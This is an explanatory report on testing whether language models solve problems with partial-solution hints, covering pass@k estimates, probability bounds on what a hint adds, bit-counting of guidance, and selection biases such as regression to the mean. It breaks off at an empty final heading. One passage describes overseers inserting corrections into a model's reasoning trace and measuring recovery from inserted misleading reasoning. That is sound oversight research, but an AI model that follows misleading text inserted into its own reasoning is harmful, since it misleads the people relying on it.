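# Whether language models can use correct partial hints to solve problems they fail alone, and how to test it fairly

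## What it means to solve a problem only with a hint

Researchers sometimes take a problem that a language model has failed, show the model the beginning of a correct solution, and count how often it can finish. As in tutoring, a right answer after a hint may depend on the hint a lot or very little.

The opening problem of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, is short enough to show this. It asks for the sum of all whole-number bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The solutions collected on Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*, a page of a competition-mathematics wiki, come down to three steps:

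1. In base b, the numeral 17 means b + 7 and the numeral 97 means 9b + 7.
2. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56.
3. Because b is above 9, b + 7 is at least 17, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. So b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

A hint that stops after step one only translates the numerals into algebra. The solver still has to notice that subtracting nine copies of b + 7 leaves a constant, which is the key idea in the problem. Suppose a model fails this problem several times and then answers 70 after seeing step one. It probably didn't guess blindly, since the exam's instructions, reproduced in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, allow any whole number from 0 to 999. But it might have reached 70 on its next try without the hint. Finding out whether step one helped requires comparing many attempts with the hint to many without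 it.

### Models, tokens and repeated attempts

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It processes text in tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates that a token averages about four characters in English. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers, and that writing is called its trace. Traces can be long. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025), a study of 15 models whose weights anyone can download, allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 128,000 characters.

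Because a trace is ordinary text, a researcher can cut it anywhere and give the opening part, called the prefix, to a different model. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each trace into ten segments and gave other models the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. They note that a trace may not faithfully record the computation inside the model that wrote it. Such a trace can still serve as a hint if the text is correct and another model can build on it.

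Two attempts at the same problem differ because the software draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model computes for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute probabilities for the next one, so a small difference early on can lead to a different answer 10,000 tokens later.

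Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, a collection of puzzles from a Stack Exchange website, measured the effect in two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They ran each model twice on 215 puzzles with the same wording. Overall accuracy moved by at most 1.4 percentage points. Yet 9 to 13 puzzles flipped in each direction, from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and this with the temperature at zero, where the draw should always take the likeliest token. (The software did add a timestamp to each prompt, which may account for some of the flips.)

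Researchers measure success over repeated attempts. The solve rate is the share of attempts at one problem that end in the correct answer, so two correct attempts out of eight give 25%. Unaided accuracy is accuracy without any hint, under the same token limit and sampling settings as the hinted attempts. Matching settings are important because, as *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) points out, a tight token limit cuts off long attempts and can make an easy problem look hard.

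A further measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If the solve rate is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@8 of about 34% and a pass@32 of about 81%. In practice the solve rate isn't known exactly, so the usual estimate of pass@k takes n attempts, of which c succeeded, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. For example, one success in eight attempts gives an estimated pass@4 of 50%. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training with hints, uses pass@k because it detects correct reasoning that a model can produce but seldom does.

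### Three claims about hints

"Hints help" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

Saying that a model solves problems only with a hint may mean only that hints raise its average accuracy. Forty of the puzzles that Sharma and colleagues used came with hints by the puzzle's own author. When the researchers withheld those hints, GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 55.3% to 44.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 50.0% to 35.0%, with most of the loss on puzzles that had two or more hints. These drops are a net four and six puzzles, and at the rerun rate given above, about two puzzles would flip each way by chance. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Average accuracy can also rise without the model solving anything it could not solve before, if it now more often solves puzzles it used to get right half the time.

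A bolder claim is that hints let a model solve problems it almost never solves alone. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave a model increasingly long prefixes of correct solutions to hard problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The average success rate was 9.1% with no prefix and 79.0% with the full one. But 9.1% is somewhat more than "almost never", and a full-length prefix leaves little to work out, so those two figures do not show how much a small piece of a solution helps. Qu and colleagues used a stricter test, keeping only problems on which their model produced no correct answer in 128 attempts. They report that even a short prefix can substantially raise the chance of success, although the model could not have written that prefix itself. Their procedure also had to handle problems on which none of the prefixes they tried led to a success.

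The strongest claim is that a hint takes a model past a fixed limit of ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines such a limit as a boundary around every problem the model would solve at least once if it had unlimited attempts. Bringing a new problem inside the boundary therefore differs from more reliably solving a problem that was already there. The paper draws this distinction for models before and after training, but it also applies to hints. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts alone and once in two with a hint, the hint has made success 500 times more likely, but the problem was already inside the boundary.

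A problem lies outside a model's boundary only if the model's unaided solve rate is exactly zero, which no finite run of failures can establish. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at about 3/128, or 2.3%, after 128 failures in a row. Li and Goyal write of models' "inherent capability limits", but their test problems are those a model solved at most once in eight attempts, and a problem solved once is inside the boundary by definition. Their results therefore bear on the claim about problems a model almost never solves, but not on whether models have fixed limits.

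### Kinds of help, and where the help goes

A hint is correct but incomplete information about how to solve a problem. The tested model is the model whose use of the hint is under study, and the guide is the stronger model or person who supplies the reasoning. Other forms of help look similar but require the tested model to do something quite different, as the base problem shows.

| Kind of help | Example for the base problem | What is left to do |
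|---|---|---|
| Partial solution | "17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7." | Find the key idea and finish |
| Given answer | "The answer is 70." | Nothing |
| Feedback on a failed attempt | "You answered 21, but you missed a divisor of 56." | Repair one step |
| General method | "To see when one expression divides another, subtract multiples until a constant remains." | Recognise that the method fits, then apply it |

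Feedback depends on what the model has just written and, unlike a partial solution, reveals that the attempt was wrong. A general method applies to many problems. *LANPO* (2025), a training method, has a model write such guides as an expert's inner monologue and instructs it to make them useful for a whole class of problems. The line between a general method and a partial solution is not sharp. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prompts for hints at three levels, of which the lightest only points to the key concept and the heaviest gives substantial guidance without giving the answer.

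A partial solution can reveal very little or nearly everything. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that |a·b| ≤ ‖a‖‖b‖ for any two vectors. A light hint is to consider the fact that ‖a − b‖² ≥ 0, which leaves most of the proof to the model. A large hint gives the full chain of inequalities, which the model need only repeat. Researchers usually express the amount of help as a hint level, the fraction of the solution shown, from 0 to 1. This fraction measures length, which is only a rough measure of how much the hint reveals. In the base problem, step one is a third of the steps but contains none of the insight, while adding step two leaves only a list of divisors to check. Length is even less reliable for raw traces, because models tend to begin by restating the question, as Li and Goyal observe. The first fifth of a trace may therefore reveal less than the first fifth of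 a polished solution.

At the other extreme, a hint meant to be partial may contain the final answer, so the tested model can succeed by copying it. This fault is known as answer leakage. To prevent this, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite its AIME solutions so that they stopped before the final step.

A researcher can put the hint in one of two places. The first is the question, where the tested model reads it as material from someone else. Qu and colleagues do this with an instruction to study the partial solution, identify the steps already there and continue from where it breaks off. The second is the start of the model's own thinking. Li and Goyal put the guide's prefix there, in place of the tested model's own opening, and the model continues from it. This requires control over the trace, which is easiest to get with models that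 researchers can download and run themselves. The same words may produce different results in the two places, because only the instruction in the question identifies the text as a partial solution to complete.

### Why researchers run these tests

One motive is to reduce cost. Cheng and colleagues would like weaker models to reuse stronger models' traces so that the strongest model doesn't have to run for every answer. Li and Goyal imagine a large model doing the difficult derivations and passing routine steps, such as checking arithmetic, to a smaller one, or models with different expertise contributing to a single line of reasoning. These arrangements all depend on a model being able to continue reasoning it did not write.

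Li and Goyal are also concerned with safety. A human or model overseer might see a model's reasoning heading somewhere unsafe and insert a correction instead of stopping the run. The correction is useless if the model ignores it, but a model that follows whatever appears in its trace would be easy to mislead, so they measure two abilities. Guidability is how often a model solves problems it fails alone when its thinking begins with a guide's partial trace. Recoverability is how often it still solves problems it can solve alone after someone inserts misleading reasoning.

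Van Adrichem and colleagues aim to use hints to forecast how large models will perform. Developers try to predict this from the results of small, cheap models, but on a hard benchmark the small models all score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. Hints raise those scores, so a researcher can fit a curve to the results at many hint levels and estimate what a larger model should score without a hint. They suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous abilities, though they have not yet tried hints on safety evaluations.

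Hints are also useful in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If a hint makes some attempts succeed, the model can learn from those.

A forecaster can use hints that help only a little, as long as the help grows predictably with model size, but an overseer needs a correction to work nearly every time.

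Li and Goyal began the tested model's thinking with part of a stronger model's trace. None of the ten models they tested this way had a solve rate above 9.2% on the mathematics problems that all ten almost always fail alone. But van Adrichem and colleagues put their hints in the question and found that accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, even in models that score near zero without help.

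## What probability theory says a hint can add

When a model fails a problem eight times and then solves it with a hint, whether the hint gave the model an ability it lacked depends on how likely the model was to write the hint itself. A short inequality expresses this relationship.

### The basic inequality

Suppose a researcher places a hint h at the start of a model's thinking and lets the model continue. The model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, no matter who wrote it, so continuing from h is just like an unaided attempt that happened to open with h. All unaided attempts either open with h or open some other way, so

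P(solves alone) = P(writes h) × P(solves given h) + P(writes another opening) × P(solves given another opening).

The last product can't be negative, and dropping it leaves

P(solves alone) ≥ P(writes h) × P(solves given h).

Besides matching settings, this requires counting the hint's tokens towards the token limit, because an unaided model would have spent those tokens writing h.

Take a hint that the model writes at the start of one attempt in 1,024, after which it succeeds half the time. Its unaided solve rate is at least 1/1,024 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,048. If the rate is no higher than that, eight unaided attempts will all fail 99.6% of the time. Eight attempts with the hint will include at least one success, also 99.6% of the time. The problem appears to go from impossible to easy, but the hint only saved about a thousandfold search. Even 128 failures in a row, the filter that Qu and colleagues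 used, would occur 94% of the time. (Estimating solve rates this low is a problem in its own right.)

The inequality also implies that a hint can multiply the solve rate by at most 1/P(writes h). If a hint makes success a thousand times more likely, the model writes that hint in at most one attempt in a thousand.

A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, it could therefore write any text that fits within the token limit, including the hint or a complete correct solution. The fixed limit of ability discussed earlier would then exclude almost nothing. The important question in practice is how small the probability of writing the hint or solution is.

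The chance of success shrinks quickly when a solution needs several ideas. If a model finds each of five ideas with probability 1/4, it finds all five in one attempt out of 1,024, and each idea that a guide supplies makes success four times as likely. In real solutions, the ideas are seldom equally hard to find. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, sampled a model on very hard problems until it produced a correct trace, then appended the opening of that trace to the problem. The model had written these prefixes itself, so it could produce them without help. On the five problems they plot, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a step that revealed the strategy, such as the use of a particular lemma, and then jumped, which means the low chance of success came mostly from that one step.

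A model can also search within a single attempt by switching from one line of reasoning to another, but it may do this badly. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed traces on AIME 2025 for loops, in which the model keeps resuming from a point it has already found to be wrong. With random sampling, loops appeared in 48% of the failed traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 28% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. A longer attempt is therefore not a reliable substitute for a hint.

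### One idea, many wordings

The inequality is true but almost useless when applied to the exact text of a hint. If a hint is 30 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, the model writes that exact text about once in a billion attempts. It might still write the same idea in half of its attempts, because the idea can be worded in many ways. For example, the opening step of the base problem could read "17 means b + 7" or "in base b, the first numeral equals b + 7".

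Linguists who work with model probabilities face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) calls it surface form competition. A model's probability for one answer is split among variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so a wrong answer with a single common spelling can get a higher probability than any one variant of the right answer. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) addresses this by assigning probability to concepts, adding up the probabilities of all the strings that express each one. Nobody can list all those strings, so the paper proposes running the model many times, grouping the outputs by meaning and using each group's share of the outputs to estimate the concept's probability.

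For hints, this gives a more useful version of the inequality:

P(solves alone) ≥ P(opens with the idea, in any wording) × average solve rate after the idea.

The average has to weight each wording by how often the model would use it. A researcher who tests only the guide's wording assumes that it works about as well as the model's own. That assumption may be wrong in either direction, since a guide may state the idea more clearly than the model would, or in a style that the model continues poorly.

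### Counting hints in bits

Probabilities like one in a billion are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. A hint that the model writes once in 1,024 attempts carries 10 bits. If the model then solves the problem half the time, success adds one more bit, so the unaided success in the example carries at most 11 bits.

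A leaked answer can also be measured in bits. A model with no idea which of the 1,000 possible AIME answers is right needs log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to learn it, so a leak of that size can raise its accuracy from 0.1% to 100%. The hint in the example supplied as much information, but the model still had to finish the solution, which a leaked answer makes unnecessary. Bits measure how much search a hint saves, not how much reasoning remains. Li and Goyal acknowledge that some of their prefixes may already contain the correct answer, and say this inflates even their low guidability scores in mathematics.

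How much information a leak adds also depends on the probabilities the model already assigns to the possible answers. If a model working on the base problem assigns a probability of one third each to 21, 49 and 70, revealing the answer adds only about 1.6 bits.

### Why hints in the question are different

The derivation assumed that the hint takes the place of text the model would have written itself, but a hint in the question is text the model only reads. A model may abandon a promising step that it wrote in its own trace, but it has a reason to keep that step when the question supplies it with an instruction to build on it. Qu and colleagues argue that this is why their hints can work even when the model would hardly ever produce such text, since it only has to understand the hint and follow the instruction.

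So a model might succeed half the time when the question includes a hint, but far less often after writing the same words itself. The experiment measured the success rate with the hint in the question, while the inequality requires the rate after the model writes the hint itself.

A similar inequality does hold for a two-stage procedure. The model first writes a partial solution, then makes a new attempt with that partial solution included in the question and the same instruction as in the experiment. The success rate of this procedure is at least the probability that the first stage produces the hint, multiplied by the solve rate measured with that hint. But this differs from simply asking the model to solve the problem, and it may do worse. *The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar procedure with 12 models on 182 hard mathematics problems. Each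 model stated the key idea of a problem and then attempted the problem with its own statement as guidance. Ten of the twelve models were less accurate than when they solved the problems directly, by as much as 15.4 percentage points.

### Priced Guidance

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, avoid the mismatch by making hints part of the procedure from the start. They want to know how likely a language model is to come up with the central idea of a research paper that appeared after its training. The chance may be far too small to measure by repeated sampling, so they put a lower bound on it by measuring how much help the model needs:

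1. The tested model reasons about what the idea might be, then asks a multiple-choice question and states a probability for each answer. Every probability must be above zero, and together they must add up to 1.
2. A guide that knows the target idea picks one of the answers. If the model gave that answer probability p, the price is −log₂ p bits.
3. The model reads the chosen answer and continues, either with another question or with a final idea.
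4. A judge compares the final idea with the target. If the judge accepts such an idea with probability q, this adds −log₂ q bits.

They call the total, K, the compression cost because a message of roughly K bits can record all the guide's choices. An unguided run follows the same steps, but the software draws each answer at random using the model's stated probabilities.

One worked example, with invented probabilities, uses ResNet, a design for image-recognition networks in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The first question is about the research field, and the model gives 45% to language processing, 25% to robotics and 30% to computer vision. The guide picks computer vision, which supplies −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits. Two more questions lead the model to the right design, bringing the total to 7.38 bits. An unguided run would make the same three choices with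 probability 2^−7.38, or about 1 in 167.

The theorem states that, for a given target,

P(unguided run succeeds) ≥ E[2^−K] ≥ 2^−E[K],

where E stands for the average over guided runs. To see why, imagine recording every random draw behind the model's reasoning in a guided run, and replaying those draws in an unguided one. Now the two runs can differ only in the answers chosen. The unguided run picks all the guide's answers with a probability equal to the product of their stated probabilities. When it does, it retraces the guided run and ends with the same idea, which the judge accepts with probability q. Multiplying the product by q gives exactly 2^−K. Other routes may also reach the target, so the true probability can only be higher. Averaging over the random draws gives the first inequality.

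The second inequality holds because runs with small K contribute most to the average of 2^−K. If K is 10 bits in half the guided runs and 20 bits in the other half, the average of 2^−K is about 1 in 2,046, whereas 2^−15, computed from the average K, is 1 in 32,768.

If every question is "which token comes next?" and only the exact original text counts as a success, the number of bits needed is −log₂ of that text's probability, and the bound becomes exact. More general questions let the guide specify a concept and leave the wording to the model. For GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, spelling out a summary of a paper's idea word for word took a median of 1,147 bits, while guiding the model to an equivalent idea took 102.

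The guide may also return to an earlier question and have the model continue again. The scheme counts bits for each return, because otherwise the guide could keep retrying until the model produced the idea by chance. Keeping the first continuation counts as 0.07 bits, and keeping the second counts as 5.3.

### What the ideas in 87 papers cost

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 papers from May to September 2026, each the top paper of its day on a popular list of machine-learning research. They excluded papers that a tested model could recall from the title alone. To pass, a proposal had to recover the paper's central object and its defining mechanism. The median number of bits needed was 69.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra. A mixture that picks one of these three models at random needed a median of 55.8 bits, which raises the lower bound on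 the chance of success about 18,000-fold. The mixture needs fewer bits because the papers that are easy for one model differ from those that are easy for another, and choosing among three models adds at most 1.6 bits.

A guide of 69.9 bits carries about as much information as seven leaked AIME answers. The corresponding lower bound on the model's success rate without the guide is around 1 in 10²¹. If that were the true rate, a model making a million attempts per second would need about 35 million years for one success. The guide would then only have saved the model searching, though the search would be too long to do in practice.

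In one run with Claude Fable 5, the target was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. The first 11.9 bits of hints identified the research field, and by 32.8 bits the model had the idea of a reusable skill library. At 62.0 bits it was told that an ontology, a system of categories and relations, organises the skills, and its proposal passed at 64.1 bits. Over the 74 papers on which Opus 5 succeeded, about 60% of the bits went to keywords. A good part of those went to hints about a keyword's first letters, which the model could request when none of the phrases it had listed was right. Much of the help therefore supplied concepts that were not among the model's own guesses.

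Wen and colleagues warn that the number of bits needed to reach one particular target doesn't have to fall before models can produce good ideas by themselves. A model can easily write a good paragraph, yet might need thousands of bits to reproduce a specific good paragraph by somebody else. Likewise, a model that would almost never think of SkillNet might often think of something equally valuable. The same caution applies to a mathematics problem with several solutions, because a model may be much less likely to find the guide's solution than to find any solution at all.

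The measured bit counts are also uncertain. The theorem concerns an average over many guided runs, while the main results use one run per paper and model. In a pilot on 40 other papers, under a looser standard of success, two separate runs of Opus 5 gave similar medians, 45.0 and 46.4 bits, but the counts for individual papers varied considerably. A better way of asking questions would also lower the counts. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the counts come from probabilities that the model states in words, so a model may score badly because it reports probabilities badly. This weakens comparisons between models, but the bound still holds because unguided runs draw from the same stated probabilities.

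### Failing to find an idea and failing to carry it out

Two models can each solve a problem about once in 2,048 attempts for different reasons. One finds the key idea in only 1 of 1,024 attempts, then completes the solution half the time. The other finds the idea in half its attempts, but then completes the solution only once in 1,024 times. Testing them without hints can't distinguish them. A hint that gives the key idea raises the first model's solve rate to 50%, but the second's to only about 0.1%.

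The inequality is informative about the first kind of model, which rarely finds the idea. If the model often solves the problem after a hint, it can do the rest, and its unaided solve rate depends on how often it finds what the hint supplied. For a model that cannot carry out the idea, P(solves given h) is close to zero, so the lower bound is too, however often the model has the idea. The bound then gives almost no information about the unaided solve rate, because the model might still solve the problem by a different route.

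Xing and colleagues investigated which kind of failure is more common. For each of their 182 problems, GPT-5.4 read the full solution and wrote a short statement of the key idea, without calculations or the answer. Three experts reviewed each statement. Giving models this statement raised the accuracy of all 12 by 17.6 to 29.7 percentage points. The researchers then sorted each model's unaided failures by whether it could state the idea itself and whether it solved the problem when given the idea.

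| Model | Unaided failures | Could not state the idea, solved with it | Could not state the idea, failed with it | Stated the idea, failed when given it | Stated the idea, solved when given it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 15.0% | 10.0% | 21.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 86 | 48.8% | 33.7% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 158 | 26.6% | 68.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

For Qwen3.6-27B, the largest group of failures came from not finding the idea. The much weaker R1-Distill-7B usually failed even when given the idea. These shares are rough because they appear to rest on one graded answer per problem in each condition. A model that solves a problem half the time could fail it once and then solve it on the second try by chance, which may account for many of GPT-5.4's failures in the last column. The overall gains in accuracy don't have this weakness because they include problems the models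 had already solved.

The supplied ideas might also have helped because GPT-5.4 had the solution when it wrote them. When it wrote them from the problem alone, three other models still gained 12.1 to 16.5 points. A step-by-step plan, also from GPT-5.4, gave the same models only 3.3 to 9.9 points. So explaining why a problem is solvable seems to help more than giving the order of the steps.

Gao and colleagues found a similar gap between producing ideas and using them. In their game, a model tries to discover a paper's idea by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. Some models first read a survey of 20 to 42 possible approaches, which either named the core idea or had a plausible decoy in its place. Naming the idea raised final scores by up to 1.25 points on a ten-point scale, with the largest gains among models that did worst without it. The weaker models could pick the right idea from the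 survey, which takes only 5.4 bits of information when there are 42 equally likely candidates, but they seldom thought of it themselves.

Other work shows models failing to carry out the guidance they are given. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) gave written plans to LLaDA, a model that generates text by refining a whole passage at once. In 59% of the classified failures, the plan was right but the model made arithmetic mistakes. Plans also turned 8% to 55% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the test. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) argues that guidance helps only if the tested model can execute the suggested strategy, and notes that human solutions often stress insight and overall structure. A small model may fail even when given the whole solution, so the curves that van Adrichem and colleagues fitted allow accuracy to level off below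 100%.

A single failed hint does not show that execution is the problem, because the key idea may come after the point where the researcher cut the solution. Showing the model more of the solution can help tell these cases apart. If the solve rate jumps when the hint includes a later step, as it did on the problems that Setlur and colleagues plotted, the shorter hint left out something the model could not find. If the rate stays low when only routine work remains, the model probably cannot do that work.

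## Choosing problems the model cannot solve alone

The calculations so far assume that the unaided solve rate is known. In an experiment it is unknown, so researchers have to identify hard problems from a limited number of failed attempts. Careless selection can produce an apparent benefit even without hints.

### What eight attempts can show

Li and Goyal took 1,507 questions from five collections of mathematics problems and kept those the model solved at most once in eight attempts. They reason that any improvement on these questions must come from the guide, since the model cannot reliably solve them alone.

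But eight attempts are too few to separate a hopeless problem from a merely difficult one. If the true solve rate is p, the chance of at most one success in eight is

(1 − p)^8 + 8p(1 − p)^7.

The first term is the chance of eight failures. The second is the chance of exactly one success, which can occur on any of the eight attempts. The table compares this filter with two stricter ones.

| True solve rate | Chance of at most 1 success in 8 | Chance of 0 in 8 | Chance of 0 in 128 |
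|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 92% | 28% |
| 5% | 94% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 81% | 43% | under 0.001% |
| 25% | 37% | 10% | under 0.001% |

A problem that the model solves on one attempt in four therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of being wrongly classified as one it cannot solve.

The same arithmetic, run in reverse, gives the highest true success rate compatible with n straight failures at 95% confidence. It is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the rate at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. For eight failures that is 31%, compared with the 2.3% already given for 128. One success in eight, which Li and Goyal's rule also allows, is compatible with a true rate of up to 47%. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of measurement errors in research on self-training, allows for this uncertainty by describing a problem with no successes as unreached at a given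 number of attempts, rather than "unsolvable".

The number of borderline problems selected depends on the collection. In a collection of 600 problems, the model might never solve 200, solve another 200 on 10% of attempts, and solve the last 200 on 25%. The rule of at most one success in eight attempts would keep all 200 problems the model never solves, about 163 of the 10% problems and about 73 of the 25% problems. Fewer than half of the selected problems would then be ones the model never solves.

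Research on training often uses a loose rule like this. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, for example, treats a question as too difficult when every response generated for it in a training step fails. A mistake does little harm in training, since the model just gets a hint it didn't need. In a test of hints, the same mistake biases the result, because problems the model could have solved alone can be counted as solved because of the hint.

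### Token limits can create hard problems

Qu and colleagues required 128 failed attempts to select a problem and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, about twice their training limit. In their experience, a model that fails a problem only because it runs out of tokens often learns during training to solve it more concisely.

A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the test setup. Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, at about 18% on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it at 68% on the same exams, with up to 32,000 new tokens per attempt. Xu and colleagues' AIME runs appear to have stopped at 8,192 tokens. That limit may explain only part of the gap, because the temperature also differed, and perhaps also whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Many problems that count as failures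 under the first setup would count as solved under the second.

A token limit can also distort the comparison between hinted and unaided attempts. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a wordier model's solutions became wordier too, and the share of its attempts that hit the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. This made the most effective training method they tried appear to be the most harmful. A hint might similarly increase cut-offs if the model imitates its wordy style, or reduce them because a model that starts halfway through a solution has less left to write. If the unaided attempts mostly end at the limit and the hinted ones finish just before it, the hint may have saved tokens without supplying any idea the model lacked. Researchers can check for this by counting cut-off attempts separately from wrong answers.

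### A gain without any hint

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a collection on any attempt. A researcher runs it eight times on each problem and keeps the problems with at most one success. About 47% of the kept problems had one success and the rest had none, so their average solve rate in these selection runs is 0.47/8, or 5.9%. When the researcher runs the model on them again without a hint, the average returns to 10%, an apparent gain of about 4 percentage points.

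This is regression to the mean. The filter favours problems on which the model was unlucky, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to new attempts. In the mixed collection of 600 problems, the model's average success rate on the selected problems is 3.7% in the selection runs and 7.9% in new ones.

Requiring zero successes in eight attempts makes the false gain larger. If every problem has a true success rate of 10%, the selected problems average 0% in the selection runs but still return to 10% when retested. More attempts per problem shrink the false gain, because fewer borderline problems then pass the filter.

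A model can fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it alone. Qu and colleagues selected problems on which their model failed all 128 attempts, then evaluated the same untrained model on them again and found a pass@1 of 0.57% and a pass@16 of 7.42%. Chance could easily produce this, since a model with a 0.57% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts 48% of the time. Half a percentage point hardly matters if the experiment measures average solve rates. But if it gives the model 16 hinted attempts and counts a problem as solved after any success, the hint will appear to have solved about 7% of the problems even if it did nothing.

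Xu and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect when they evaluated an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on the AIME problems, with 128 attempts per problem each time. In the first evaluation, 25 problems had no successes. In the second, the same model "newly solved" 7 of those 25, each exactly once. Requiring at least two successes before counting a problem would have removed all seven, but that rule worked less well in general. The researchers had 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which give 110 before-and-after pairs. Across all the pairs, 17.6% of the unreached problems appeared newly solved under the one-success rule and 5.8% under the two-success rule. When they pooled the 11 evaluations, for 1,408 attempts per problem, only 10 of the 60 problems had no successes.

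Setting the temperature to zero does not stop answers from flipping between runs, as the puzzle reruns by Sharma and colleagues showed. In a similar test on 200 problems, Xu and colleagues found that most flips came from the server handling many requests at once. Between two runs, 16 answers flipped when the server handled 64 requests at a time, compared with four when it handled one at a time.

### The fresh unaided baseline

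The attempts used to select problems understate the model's ability on them, because the researcher chose the problems partly for their low scores in those attempts. The remedy is to measure the baseline with new attempts on the selected problems, again without a hint. These attempts did not affect the selection, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the model's true unaided solve rate on those problems, however loose the filter was. Subtracting this average from the solve rate with the hint gives the hint's effect.

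Li and Goyal's guidability score is the solve rate with hints, without subtracting a fresh baseline measured without hints. It may therefore include some successes that the models would have had anyway. These could only raise the scores, so they cannot explain why the scores are so low on problems that all the models fail.

A fresh baseline becomes too low again if researchers drop problems that the model solves on the new attempts, because those attempts have then been used for selection. If the model solves a selected problem on 30% of the new attempts, the problem has to stay, even if it seems too easy, or the whole set needs a third round of attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues separated their attempts in this way when they ranked models by accuracy. They drew the true ranking from one pool of unaided attempts and tested their ranking methods on another.

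Selection can also inflate the success rate with hints. If a researcher tries several guides or hint lengths, picks the one with the most successes and reports those same successes, the reported score is partly luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a case of the winner's curse. For each problem, Qu and colleagues choose the shortest of several prefixes that led to a correct answer. This is a reasonable way to prepare training data, but measuring how well the chosen prefix works would require new attempts.

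### Comparing problem by problem

The hinted and unaided attempts should cover the same problems, so that neither condition gets easier ones by chance. For each problem, the researcher subtracts the fresh unaided solve rate from the hinted one, then averages the differences. Both conditions also need the same number of attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so comparing eight hinted attempts with one unaided attempt would make a useless hint look very helpful.

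The uncertainty of the average gain depends mainly on the number of problems. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with a true unaided solve rate of 10%, and a hint raises the rate to 50% on half of them and does nothing for the others. The average gain is 20 points. Attempts at the same problem are not independent, because a hint that helps on one attempt tends to help on the others. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the 100 per-problem differences in solve rate accounts for this, and is ±5.3 points with eight attempts per problem in each condition. Treating the 800 attempts in each condition as independent gives ±3.8 points, which is too narrow.

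With 64 attempts per problem, the two methods differ even more. The first gives ±1.3 points and the second ±4.1, because extra attempts don't reduce the uncertainty about whether another 100 problems would respond the same way. The margin for the wider interval is about 2 times the standard deviation of the differences, divided by the square root of the number of problems. In their ranking experiment, Van Adrichem and colleagues treated the problems as fixed and counted only the randomness of the attempts, which answers a narrower question about those particular problems.

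Identifying the individual problems that a hint helped the model solve takes far more evidence. With 128 attempts on each side, one success with the hint against none without it doesn't show that the hint helped, because a single success is as likely to fall on either side by chance. Five against none is the smallest such result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If a researcher applies this 5% test to 60 problems, up to three may still pass by luck. Xu and colleagues therefore compared each problem's new result with the pooled baseline of 1,408 attempts and adjusted the threshold to limit the expected share of false findings. They checked this method by leaving each of the 11 evaluations of the untrained model out of the pool in turn and treating it as the new result. The test never detected an improvement.

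### Problems one model fails and problems all models fail

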